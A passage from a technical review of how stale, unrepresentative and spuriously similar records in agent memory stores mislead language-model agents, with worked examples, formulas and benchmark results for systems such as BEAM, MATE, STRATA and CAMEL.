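If retrieval returns a stale record 60% of the time (ξ = 0.6) and the agent follows it 70% of the time (η = 0.7), the loss is 42 percentage points, and the good records must add more than that for a net gain. Revocation reduces how often stale records are retrieved. A more sceptical agent follows them less often, but it may also make less use of its good records.

Revocation can work only if the agent sees a conflict. Xu and colleagues' calendar accepted the outdated request, so a system that treated this reply as the outcome would count the failure as further support for the old record. Changes can also be indirect. *TRACE* (2026) uses 200 test cases in which a later observation makes an earlier belief inapplicable without contradicting it. If the van's owners replace it with a taller lorry, every stored tunnel trip becomes useless, even though there is no new record about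 the tunnel. A key such as "tunnel, light traffic" would not connect the change of vehicle to those trips.

### Checking before and after acting

Sun and Zhang's experiments show how much a check can help when the agent can see the current facts. The lake is a grid of 64 squares, about a quarter of them holes at the start, and the agent has a map that was accurate before some of the squares changed. It also sees the whole current grid, so it could ignore the map. The table shows results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, after clusters of squares changed, with the grid given as text.

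| Use of the old map | Reached the goal | Fell into a hole |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| Map as stored | 14.4% | 74.4% |
| One check of the whole map | 16.0% | 66.0% |
| Check in batches of ten entries | 32.8% | 31.6% |

The agent died two and a half times as often with the unchecked map as with no map. Its fatal runs averaged 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for successful ones, which suggests that it walked straight into squares the map listed as safe. Checking ten entries at a time removed most of the extra deaths, but a single check of all 64 removed few.

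Better checking would not have helped much more, since the success rate barely changed when the researchers supplied perfect labels for stale entries. The agent sometimes stepped into a hole that was visible in the grid, even after the system had removed the false entry. Two of the other three models generally did about as well or better without a map, which is reasonable when the current grid already shows everything they need. A map would be more useful to an agent that could see only the squares around it, but that agent could check fewer entries.

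The check depends on how well the model perceives its surroundings. GPT-4o was much worse at spotting stale entries when it saw the grid as an image. When an entry recorded a square as safe, GLM-5.1 marked it stale about as often if the square was still safe as if it had become a hole, so its check was almost useless.

An agent can also act first and then inspect the result. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, agents that used the old form and then checked what the service had stored corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs, while those that did not check failed in 183 of 184. Instructing agents to inspect the result raised success from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete. When the documentation left out the meaning of the numbers, the instruction raised success from 23% to 69%, because the stored task showed the meaning in words, such as "Highest" or "Low". Agents given the instruction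 made 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience.

The service can help by returning the stored item after every change. With complete documentation, this raised the success rate from 45% to 79% and took 4.6 model calls on average. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received a visibly wrong item and made no further attempt to correct it.

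The agent can check the calendar after acting, because it can add the missing guests a moment later. But it may be unable to reverse the payment to an old address, so it has to confirm the address before it sends the money.

### Rewriting records for the present

Li and colleagues' system, MATE, updates old trajectories after retrieval and before the model reads them. It replaces old commands with their current equivalents from a fixed table, but only when a command matches an entry exactly. It also removes old instructions and shortens the text. With these updated records, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 81.3% of tasks and the 72-billion-parameter model solved 93.3%. Without the table, but with the other steps, the smaller model solved 51.5%.

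Someone can write such a table only if they know what changed, as when a software company renames a command and publishes the new name. A table can't correct the bridge records, because nobody can convert an old 22-minute crossing into the correct time for a single lane without measuring some new crossings. Condensing the records at the same time can also remove information the agent needs. On a travel-planning benchmark, the larger model met all the requirements in 11.3% of cases with full trajectories and in 6.4% with MATE's shorter version.

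Some records don't need rewriting when a default changes, because the recorded actions never relied on it. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the mail client changed who receives a reply if the sender doesn't specify anyone. The agents had always specified the recipients, so even those with out-of-date experience succeeded every time.

### When the old conditions return

Deleting a stale record is safe only if the old conditions will not return. Suppose the bridge repairs last three months. An agent that deletes its records of earlier crossings will have to relearn the normal crossing times when the lane reopens. If its newer records show that the tunnel is faster, it may not try the bridge for a long time.

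*LongBusBench* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested this on simulated bus routes based on real ones in four Chinese cities. When a bus is late, more passengers are waiting at each stop, so it falls further behind and the bus after it catches up. The controller can prevent this by holding some buses at stops for up to 90 seconds. Every 15 minutes, a language model chose one of seven programs for holding buses, using a record of how each had performed.

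Each test lasted eight hours. One set of conditions applied for the first hour, a different set for the next four, and the first set again for the last three. During the middle period, the program that had been best at the start was at least 10% worse than the best alternative. The agent received no notice of either change.

The researchers' system, MEMBus, suspends a record when evidence no longer supports it and reactivates it if new evidence does. They compared it with an ExpeL-style agent that chose from the same programs. MEMBus abandoned the stale program after 2.47 hours and the other agent after 3.75. When the first conditions returned, MEMBus went back to the original program in 98% of the cases where it had left that program, compared with 12% for the other agent. Passengers waited 5.9% less with MEMBus in the last three hours and 3.0% less over the whole day.

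When the parts of the system were added one at a time, updating records as new results arrived reduced waiting over the day by 3.3%, and suspending records reduced it by a further 1.0%. Reactivating records then reduced it by 1.1% over the day and by 7.1% in the last three hours, when there was an old program to go back to.

The evidence for reactivating a program came from running two programs from the same traffic conditions and comparing them. A simulator allows this comparison even for a program the agent has stopped using. A real bus company would have to try the suspended program on the road occasionally to find out whether it worked again.

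## Unrepresentative memories: what the store leaves out

A memory store is unrepresentative when its records give a biased picture of what the available actions lead to. Each record may be accurate and current, but the bias comes from what is missing, such as failed attempts, actions that nobody took, or any sign of which step in a trajectory produced the result. For example, a bus company's records would contain nothing about programs it had never run, even if traffic never changed.

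### Successes without attempts

Many agents store only successful attempts. Li and colleagues' household agent, for example, drew on 252 successful trajectories and no failures. Suppose a customer-service agent can handle a type of request with action A, which works 30% of the time, or action B, which works 60% of the time. It has tried A 200 times and B 20 times, so its store holds about 60 successes with A and 12 with B. If it repeats the action with the most recorded successes, it chooses A and succeeds half as often as it would with B. If it copies a record at random, it chooses A 83% of the time and succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 45% if it chose between A and B by tossing a coin.

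The number of stored successes for an action is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so it partly reflects how often the agent chose that action. A succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts (30%) and B in 12 of 20 (60%), so at these rates B would need more than 100 attempts to overtake A in this store. The agent can correct for this by keeping a count of attempts for each action, without storing the failed trajectories.

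A store of successes can still be useful. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the strict filter that kept only correct outputs gave the best results. But their agents used each record as a worked example for a similar task, and a correct example helps however many failures came before it. The bias matters when an agent chooses between actions and treats the number of records as evidence.

A success rate also doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a memory that succeeded in its only use with one that succeeded in 97 of 100. The first ranks higher by success rate alone. The paper's system, BEAM, instead describes the probability that a memory will help with a beta distribution, with one parameter for positive evidence and one for negative. If both parameters start at 1 and each success or failure adds 1 to the matching one, the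 first memory gets an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the second gets 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.02. BEAM uses a small trained network to predict both parameters from the task and the memory, rather than counting outcomes, so it can value the same memory differently for different tasks.

An agent may fail to act on the counts even when it can see them. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, created 256 recurring tasks with two tools each. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. After one more run, a language model wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a system that distils lessons from successes and failures. The same model then chose a tool for the next run, with the log, the last result and the lesson in its prompt.

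When the better tool had failed by chance, models given the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With the same log but an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, they did so 0.4% of the time. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 when it didn't. Without that statement, the failure could reasonably suggest that the tool had just broken, but the lesson added no evidence for this. The effect was clear in six of the eleven models and below 10 points in the other five.

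Nakayashiki also tried changing the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the figure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes as after failures, with the option of saying nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

### Actions the old policy never took

Counts can also mislead if the agent used its actions in different situations. If it saved B for easy requests, the 60% reflects the requests as much as the action. Off-policy evaluation deals with this problem by estimating how well a new policy π would do from records that an old policy π₀ produced. It relies on the overlap condition, which requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take:

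$$\pi_0(a\mid s)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad\pi(a\mid s)>0.$$

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this condition full support. If it holds, the importance-weighted estimate of the new policy's average reward is correct on average:

$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i.$$

A record gets more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the recorded action in the recorded situation. Suppose on each of 100 rainy mornings the van's previous driver took the bridge with probability 0.9 and the tunnel with probability 0.1. The 90 bridge trips averaged 38 minutes and the 10 tunnel trips averaged 30, so the overall average was 37.2. To evaluate a policy that always takes the tunnel, each tunnel trip gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each bridge trip gets a weight of zero. The estimate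 is 10 × 10 × 30 / 100 = 30 minutes, which is right but based on only ten trips.

Now suppose the new policy always takes a ferry that the old driver never used. It would never take the bridge or the tunnel, so every record gets a weight of zero and the estimate is zero minutes. If the ferry takes 50 minutes, the estimate is 50 minutes too low. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the error equals the expected reward from the untried actions and remains even with unlimited data. As with untried acts in Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula, the zero can make the ferry look better or worse than the tunnel, depending on how the agent scores outcomes.

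Reweighting the records would not help, because weights only change how much each existing record counts. Imagine two rivers, identical except that the ferry takes 15 minutes on one and 90 on the other. A driver who never takes the ferry will leave the same records at both, so any calculation from the records alone must give the same answer for both rivers. To tell them apart, the driver needs a trial crossing, a timetable or some assumption about ferries.

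Importance weighting also requires the probability with which the old policy chose each action, which the van's table does not include. An agent that always picks its highest-rated action chooses it with probability 1 and every other action with probability 0, so its records satisfy the overlap condition only for policies that make the same choices. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that people who build systems for one-step decisions often add a little randomness to the choices so that they can reuse the data.

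For longer tasks, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. Only about one trajectory in a million (2²⁰) will match the new policy at every step, and the others will have a weight of zero. Jiang and Xie describe methods that avoid this by estimating the value of each action in each state. The records then have to cover the states that the new policy reaches and the actions it takes there, but not its whole trajectories. This works if the state contains everything that affects what happens next.

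Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with untried actions. Forbidding them is safe, but it rules out the ferry even if the ferry is the fastest route. Guessing their rewards from similar records works well only if the guesses are accurate. Limiting how often the new policy may take them worked particularly well in the experiments and took little compute.

### Pessimism about rarely tried actions

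An action with only a few records can mislead an agent almost as badly as an untried one. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of records, often responds with pessimism, ranking actions by a cautious estimate of their value. If an action succeeded at a rate *p̂* in *n* attempts, then with 95% confidence its true rate is at least

$$\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

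In this table, C and D are two more actions that the customer-service agent could take.

| Action | Successes | Attempts | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 200 | 30% | 21% |
| B | 12 | 20 | 60% | 33% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0 | unknown | 0% |

An agent that goes by success rates or remembers only the highest return picks C after a single success, while a pessimistic agent picks B. Jiang and Xie show that, as long as the bounds hold, the pessimistic agent loses at most the difference between the best action's true success rate and that action's lower bound. If B is the best action and its true success rate is 60%, the loss is at most 27 percentage points, however poorly the records cover the other actions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, for one class of problems, no method can do substantially better with the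 same records.

The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, is that the agent avoids good actions it knows little about. If B had succeeded in three of five attempts, its rate would still be 60%, but its lower bound would be 5%. The agent would then choose A, which succeeds half as often. If C or D actually works 90% of the time, the agent misses out until it tries that action.

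Pessimism suits offline learning because the learner cannot collect more data. An agent with a memory store keeps acting, so it can also learn by trying things. BEAM, for example, draws a random number from each memory's distribution and retrieves the memories with the highest draws. A memory with little evidence has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for BEAM to retrieve and test it. This makes more sense for choosing a delivery route, where a bad choice adds a few minutes, than for making a payment that the agent can't reverse.

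### Which step earned the result

When an agent stores a whole successful trajectory, it records every action in it as part of a success, including useless and harmful ones. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents often succeed despite unnecessary steps, and that a failure at step 15 may result from a decision at step 3. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment.

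Suppose the van's agent phones the tunnel operator before every trip. The call takes two minutes and never changes the route. Every fast trip in the store includes a call, so calling seems to be part of what makes a trip fast. The overlap problem recurs here within a trajectory. Because the store contains no trips without a call, the agent can't discover from its records that calling is useless.

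Lee and colleagues tell the model that writes their agent's memories to give evidence from the trajectory that each key decision was necessary for success, and to state when each lesson applies and when it doesn't. This may prevent careless lessons, but one trajectory can't show what would have happened if the agent had decided differently.

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents interpret their failures. The agents started with empty stores and learned only from failed attempts, on tasks that the same model had already failed three times. They weren't told the outcomes and had to work out what had gone wrong from their observations.

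In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching ten drawers and then found the statue on the first shelf it checked. It left the statue there, went on looking for the lamp and ran out of steps. In the lesson it stored, the agent praised its exhaustive search and advised future agents to finish one type of container before starting another.

Three annotators checked the stored lessons for errors of this kind. The table shows the percentage of updates with each error for two of the systems, ReasoningBank and Evo-Harness, which compiles lessons into general strategies and specialised procedures. An update can contain several errors.

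| Tasks | Model and system | Credits a failing step | Blames the wrong cause | Loses a condition or overstates | Gives harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| Household | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 34.0 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
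| Customer service | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| Customer service | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |

The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generally made fewer errors, but on customer service it credited failing steps slightly more often than Qwen3.5-27B did with the same system. In one example of a lost condition, an agent turned "go back before a new search" into a rule to always go back from a results page.

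When Zhao and colleagues removed the faulty lessons and kept only those that people had verified as correct, the agents solved somewhat more of the tasks the lessons came from in all five configurations tested. But on new tasks, four of the five did no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons were often tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Learning from successes helped much more on new tasks than learning from failures, probably because a successful trajectory shows a complete procedure that works. However, the successes came from tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts, so the two groups differed in task difficulty as well as outcome. An agent still needs to count its failures to know how often an action works.

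More detailed records make it easier to find the cause of a failure. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, planted a fault in one of three parts of an agent's memory system: its stored skills, its record of progress on the task, or its rule for retrieving skills. They asked a language model which part was faulty. Always naming the same part would have been right 33.3% of the time. The model was right 13.0% of the time when it saw only the outcome, 37.0% when it saw the trajectory, and 64.8% when it saw a fuller log that also included the agent's progress and the skills retrieved at each step. The trajectory contained no trace of a skill the agent had failed to retrieve, and the model never identified that fault without the fuller log.

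### Testing a memory by removing or replaying it

The surest way to find out what a memory contributes is to run the same task with and without it. When BEAM retrieves several memories for a training task, it runs the task once with all of them and again with each one left out. If *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *R*⁻ⁱ is the result without memory *i*, the memory's contribution is

$$A_i=R-R^{-i}.$$

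In *MemRL*, by contrast, all memories in the same prompt get the same update. BEAM's method can still go wrong when two memories contain the same good advice, because the agent still succeeds when either one is removed, so both contributions come out as zero. BEAM partly corrects for this by also counting how often runs that included a memory succeeded. A language-model agent can also, by chance, solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single failure after removing a memory is weak evidence that the memory was useful.

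*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that takes less work because it does not repeat the task. After each trajectory, the paper's system, Anchor, has a language model choose up to five important decisions, write a lesson from each, and judge whether the original action was good or bad. Anchor then returns the agent's model to the situation of each decision and, without carrying out any action, compares the probabilities the model assigns to each action with and without the lesson.

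To measure the change, Anchor uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *P*ᵐ are the probabilities without and with the lesson, and *P̄* is their average, it is

$$M=\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{\bar P(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a P^m(a)\log_2\frac{P^m(a)}{\bar P(a)}.$$

The divergence ranges from 0 bits, when the lesson changes nothing, to at most 1 bit. Suppose the van's model gives the bridge a probability of 0.8 on a rainy day, and a lesson about the slow crossing on day 3 lowers it to 0.3. The divergence is then 0.19 bits. Anchor requires at least 0.12 bits for a lesson from a bad action and at least 0.05 bits for a lesson from a good one.

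Anchor also checks the direction of the change. A lesson from a good action must make that action the model's top choice and raise its probability by at least 0.04. A lesson from a bad action must lower that action's probability by at least 0.10 or make another action the top choice. The van's lesson passes if the model rated the bridge crossing a bad choice.

Yin and colleagues tested this on 402 new household tasks with Qwen3.5-27B.

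| Lessons in the store | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.19% |
| All | 73.38% |
| Those that changed the probabilities enough | 74.88% |
| Those that also changed them in the right direction | 96.27% |
| As above, but only from good actions | 86.82% |
| As above, but only from bad actions | 83.83% |

Checking the direction of the change added 21 points, but checking its size made little difference. The final store held 41% fewer lessons than the store that kept them all. Lessons from bad actions also helped when the agent had lessons from good ones, which the failure-only agents of Zhao and colleagues lacked.

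However, the test depends on the model's own judgement of which actions were good. If the model counts the search of the ten drawers as good, a lesson that makes the agent search drawers more readily will pass. On the household tasks, Anchor also compares only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so it would treat "go to drawer 2" and "go to shelf 1" as the same action and miss a lesson that only sent the agent to a better place. The improvement on new tasks is good evidence that the selected lessons were useful as a group, but passing the test doesn't show that a particular lesson leads to a better outcome.

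### When a few records are enough

A small store can be enough if the agent fails at new tasks in the same way as it failed at the recorded ones. Yu and colleagues developed memories from failures on 16 retail customer-service tasks and tested them on 86 unseen tasks. With its starting memory, which contained no skills, the agent solved 54.1% of the unseen tasks. Every version of the developed memory that the agent retrieved from raised this by 9.0 to 17.4 percentage points. The agent never used one version because of a faulty retrieval rule, and the 3.8-point gain with that version was within the range of chance.

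The new tasks involved other customers and orders, but the agent still often agreed to a return or an exchange without making the call to carry it out. A handful of failures is enough to teach an agent to check that it has done what it promised. With the best memory, the share of required database changes the agent made rose by 17.7 percentage points, almost the same as its gain in solved tasks.

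The stored skills may have contributed little of this. The memory also included rules for tracking which goals were still open and for deciding when to retrieve a skill. On the full set of 114 retail tasks, an agent with the skills and these rules solved 83.6%, and one that tracked its goals but had no skills solved 82.0%. When the researchers put all the tool skills in the prompt at every turn and let the model decide when to use them, it solved only 65.6%.

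The same approach brought no measurable gain on airline tasks. The agent already solved 73% of one set of new tasks and 81% of another, and few of its remaining failures were the kind the memory could fix. A similar mismatch may explain why the lessons in Zhao and colleagues' study rarely helped with new tasks. Those lessons came from tasks that each model had failed repeatedly, and the problems that made those tasks so hard may not have been common in the new ones.

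Memories that record general working habits can help even with different kinds of task. *Memory Transfer Learning* tested coding agents on six benchmarks, each time using only memories from the other five. The tasks ranged from short programming puzzles to repairing large software projects and reproducing scientific results. With memories written as short general insights, GPT-5-mini solved 56.0% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 52.3% without memory, a gain of about 18 tasks out of some 490. Most of the benefit came from habits such as testing a change before submitting it, and only 5.5% came from algorithms.

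Raw trajectories raised the average by one point but lowered the score on two of the six benchmarks. On one of these, a set of command-line terminal tasks, the score fell from 31.5% to 27.0%. In another example, a stored trajectory contained a command that had caused an error in the original task, and the agent that followed the trajectory also ran into an error.

The average score on three benchmarks rose steadily as the researchers increased the pool of insights from a quarter of its full size to the whole. A larger store also helped in Go, where a store cut to 1% of its size made predictions worse than having none. But the coding pool grew with records from many kinds of task, whereas a thousand more trips by a driver who never takes the ferry would still not include a ferry crossing.

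## Spurious similarity: cases that look alike but call for different actions

Even when an agent has stored the right action, it can be misled if retrieval returns the wrong record. This can happen because of spurious similarity, where two cases share features that do not determine the right action. For example, instructions for melting tin and for solidifying it share most of their words, and two Go positions that differ by a single stone can have different best moves.

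### When a nearby record is good evidence

Nearest-neighbour retrieval assumes that an action has similar values in similar situations. To make this exact, suppose the value of action *a* changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance *d* between two situations:

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|\le L\,d(s,s').$$

The agent estimates the value by averaging the outcomes of the *k* nearest records in which it took that action. This average can be wrong because the action has a different value in those situations, and because outcomes vary by chance. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and vary independently, then with 95% confidence

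$$|\hat Q(s,a)-Q(s,a)|\le \frac{L}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(s,s_i)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2k}}.$$

For *L* = 0.5, a mean distance of 0.1 and *k* = 10, the distance term is 0.05 and the chance term is 0.43. The neighbours are close enough, but there are too few of them. Using more neighbours reduces the chance term but brings in more distant records. If records are spread evenly over two dimensions, ten times as many neighbours lie about 3.2 times as far away:

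| Neighbours | Mean distance | Distance term | Chance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

*k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) splits the error in the same way. Close neighbours become rare as the number of dimensions grows. In *Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation* (2021), the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows as ε⁻ᵖ in *p* dimensions. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 100 samples in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the accuracy of nearest-neighbour averages depends on how many of them the data vary along.

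For tasks with several steps, *L* also has to cover what happens later. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) derives

$$L=L_r+\gamma\,C_p\,Q_{\max},$$

where *L*ᵣ limits how fast the immediate reward changes with the situation, *C*ₚ limits how fast the probabilities of the next states change, γ is the discount and *Q*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible value. With *L*ᵣ = 0.1, *C*ₚ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and *Q*ₘₐₓ = 10, *L* is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Most of it comes from the future, so two situations can offer almost the same immediate reward and still differ considerably in value.

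*Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes smoothness assumptions like these as standard. The proofs assume a distance measure under which close situations have similar values, but they do not provide one. An agent's embedding may place situations with very different values close together.

### When the distance leaves out what matters

Suppose the van sometimes carries gas bottles, which are not allowed in the tunnel. The store records rain and traffic but not the load. Two mornings with the same readings are at distance zero, yet the tunnel is a good choice with flour on board and forbidden with gas. No value of *L* satisfies the condition, because *L* times zero is always zero. More records would not help, because the tunnel's average would settle at a mixture of the two cases.

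The agent may still do well for years. Suppose the gas loads always left in the rush hour and the other loads never did. The nearest records in heavy traffic would then all show the bridge, and the agent would always choose correctly, although the ban has nothing to do with traffic. If the gas depot moves its collections to midday, the nearest records are tunnel trips in light traffic, and the van has to turn back at the tunnel entrance. The roads and the ban have not changed, and every record is still true. The agent would have scored perfectly on a test using the old trips, because heavy traffic and gas loads always occurred together in them.

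A text embedding may contain the deciding feature but give it little weight. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that semantic similarity is usually defined mainly by topic, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to training, in which encoders learn what words mean from the words around them. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

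*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied encoders that match text with images and found that adding "not" moved a text's embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding therefore encoded the negation, but two vectors of equal length that differ by 31% of that length still have a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95. Further training can help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* retrained an encoder on examples written by a language model, and the encoder then did much better on negation tests and about as well as before on general ones.

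### Opposite procedures in the same store

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. On tasks that involved finding a living thing, Hermes, an open-source agent with built-in memory, retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while an agent without memory solved the task.

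Across all the ScienceWorld tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 with Flash, compared with 75.7 for the agent without memory. The two agents are different programs, so memory may not explain the whole gap. ReasoningBank, which stores general advice rather than exact procedures, averaged 87.9. Zhu and colleagues argue that exact procedures are more useful and more dangerous because the agent can execute them directly.

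The STRATA system tags each procedure with its operation and object, such as "cool" and "tin". Its similarity score gives 65% of the weight to embeddings, 5% to shared words and 30% to tag overlap, which is the number of tags two items share divided by the number of distinct tags across both. For a task about cooling tin, a procedure for heating tin and one for cooling lead both have a tag overlap of one third. The tags therefore can't distinguish the wrong procedure for the same metal from a useful procedure for a different metal.

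For this reason, STRATA also links procedures with opposite operations. When it retrieves one, it adds the other to the prompt with a warning not to confuse the two. A program creates the links from a list of only two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete. The table shows average scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Tasks | No links | Links placed by hand | Links from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
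| ScienceWorld | 78.7 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | 89.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Web (WebArena) | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

The web tasks gained little, which fits the explanation because they rarely involve opposite operations. The 18-point gain on ScienceWorld is less certain than its size suggests, because there were only 23 tasks. Moving one task from −100 to 100 raises the average by 8.7 points, so the gain could come from about two tasks. The household results are better evidence because they cover 134 tasks.

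The list has no entry for living and non-living things, so the links would not prevent a mix-up between those two goals. In three tasks designed as traps, STRATA supplied the warning and the right procedure every time, but the agent's success also depended on whether the model followed the warning. The tags mattered more than the links overall, since removing the tags lowered scores by 13.1 points on average, compared with 6.5 for removing the links.

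A list of opposites would also miss most look-alikes in other fields. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, some coding agents failed because they took wrong assumptions from memories that only superficially resembled the task. Others applied a practice that had worked elsewhere but conflicted with the new task's requirements. Li and colleagues note that memory systems generally pass retrieved experience to the agent without testing whether the assumptions behind it hold for the current task.

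*COUNTERMEM* includes such a test, with 60 pairs of tasks in which the new task resembles the old one but no longer meets a condition for using the stored correction. It counts a use as harmful only when the agent selects a record and acting on it makes the outcome worse. The rate of harm depends on the denominator. If an agent retrieves 60 look-alikes, selects ten and does harm with four, the rate is 40% per selected record but only 7% per retrieved record. A high rate per selected record suggests poor selection, even if the agent ignores most of the records it retrieves.

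### Patterns that come from a common cause

Patterns across many stored records can also mislead an agent. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes three ways two things can occur together in a store even though neither affects the other.

In observed confounding, a recorded third factor causes both. When a household task is to cool an object, agents tend to visit the fridge early, and they also tend to succeed. The store therefore suggests that visiting the fridge early leads to success on any task. The correlation between the two was 0.62, but it fell to 0.03 after the researchers accounted for the type of task. For continuous variables, they make this adjustment with the partial correlation

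$$r_{XY|C}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XC}\,r_{YC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XC}^2)(1-r_{YC}^2)}},$$

where each *r* on the right is the ordinary correlation between two of the variables.

For example, if *X* and *Y* correlate at 0.62 with each other and at 0.80 and 0.76 with a third factor *C*, the partial correlation is 0.012/0.39 = 0.03, so almost all of the original correlation came from *C*.

In unrecorded confounding, the common cause is missing from the records. An online seller with a large marketing budget may describe its products as "premium" and also sell products that meet most buyers' requirements. A shopping agent that records the descriptions and the successful purchases but not the budgets can't adjust for budget, so it may conclude that "premium" means a product will meet a buyer's requirements.

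Collider bias can make unrelated features look related because of how cases were selected. Suppose a catalogue has 400 products, with 100 in each combination of cheap or expensive and suitable or unsuitable. A search page shows every product that is cheap or suitable, and the agent stores what it sees. Half of the 200 cheap products it stores are suitable, but all 100 expensive ones are, because the page left out the unsuitable ones. Price now seems to predict suitability, although the two are unrelated in the full catalogue. Storing only successes can have the same effect.

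*The Trap of Trajectory* uses a similar example but predicts that the agent will conclude a cheap product is more likely to be suitable, the opposite of what happens here. The agent would reach that conclusion only if the search page especially favoured products that are both cheap and suitable.

The researchers identified 21,972 such patterns in logs of household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. They planted the patterns in agents' memory records and asked questions meant to elicit the mistake, such as whether a task would succeed given that the agent had visited the fridge first. The table shows results for household tasks with the model Qwen3.6-27B. A-Mem retrieves notes by their embeddings, and AriGraph stores them in a graph. CAMEL is the paper's proposed correction. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent relied on the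 planted pattern.

| Memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Observed confounding | Unrecorded confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| A-Mem with CAMEL | 83.9 | 20.5 | 42.5 | 14.8 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |
| AriGraph with CAMEL | 93.8 | 33.7 | 58.1 | 27.4 |

Memory raised accuracy on ordinary tasks but also made agents much more likely to follow the misleading patterns. According to the paper, a system that finds related records well finds misleading ones just as well. Part of this increase comes from the test's design, because an agent without memory never sees the planted records. The test shows that agents will use such patterns, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary stores contain them.

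### Removing what records have in common

CAMEL changes the embeddings and needs no extra calls to a language model. It treats each embedding as the sum of a part specific to the record and a part that comes from the context in which the agent wrote it, such as the room, the type of task and the current goal. Records written in the same step share that context. CAMEL therefore stores each new embedding *h* as

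$$\tilde h=h-\mu,$$

where μ is the average of the embeddings already written in that step. Suppose a step produces three records with embeddings (5, 1), (5, 3) and (5, 2). CAMEL stores them as (5, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The shared 5 disappears from the later records, but the first keeps it because there was nothing to subtract yet. A step with only one record gets no correction at all.

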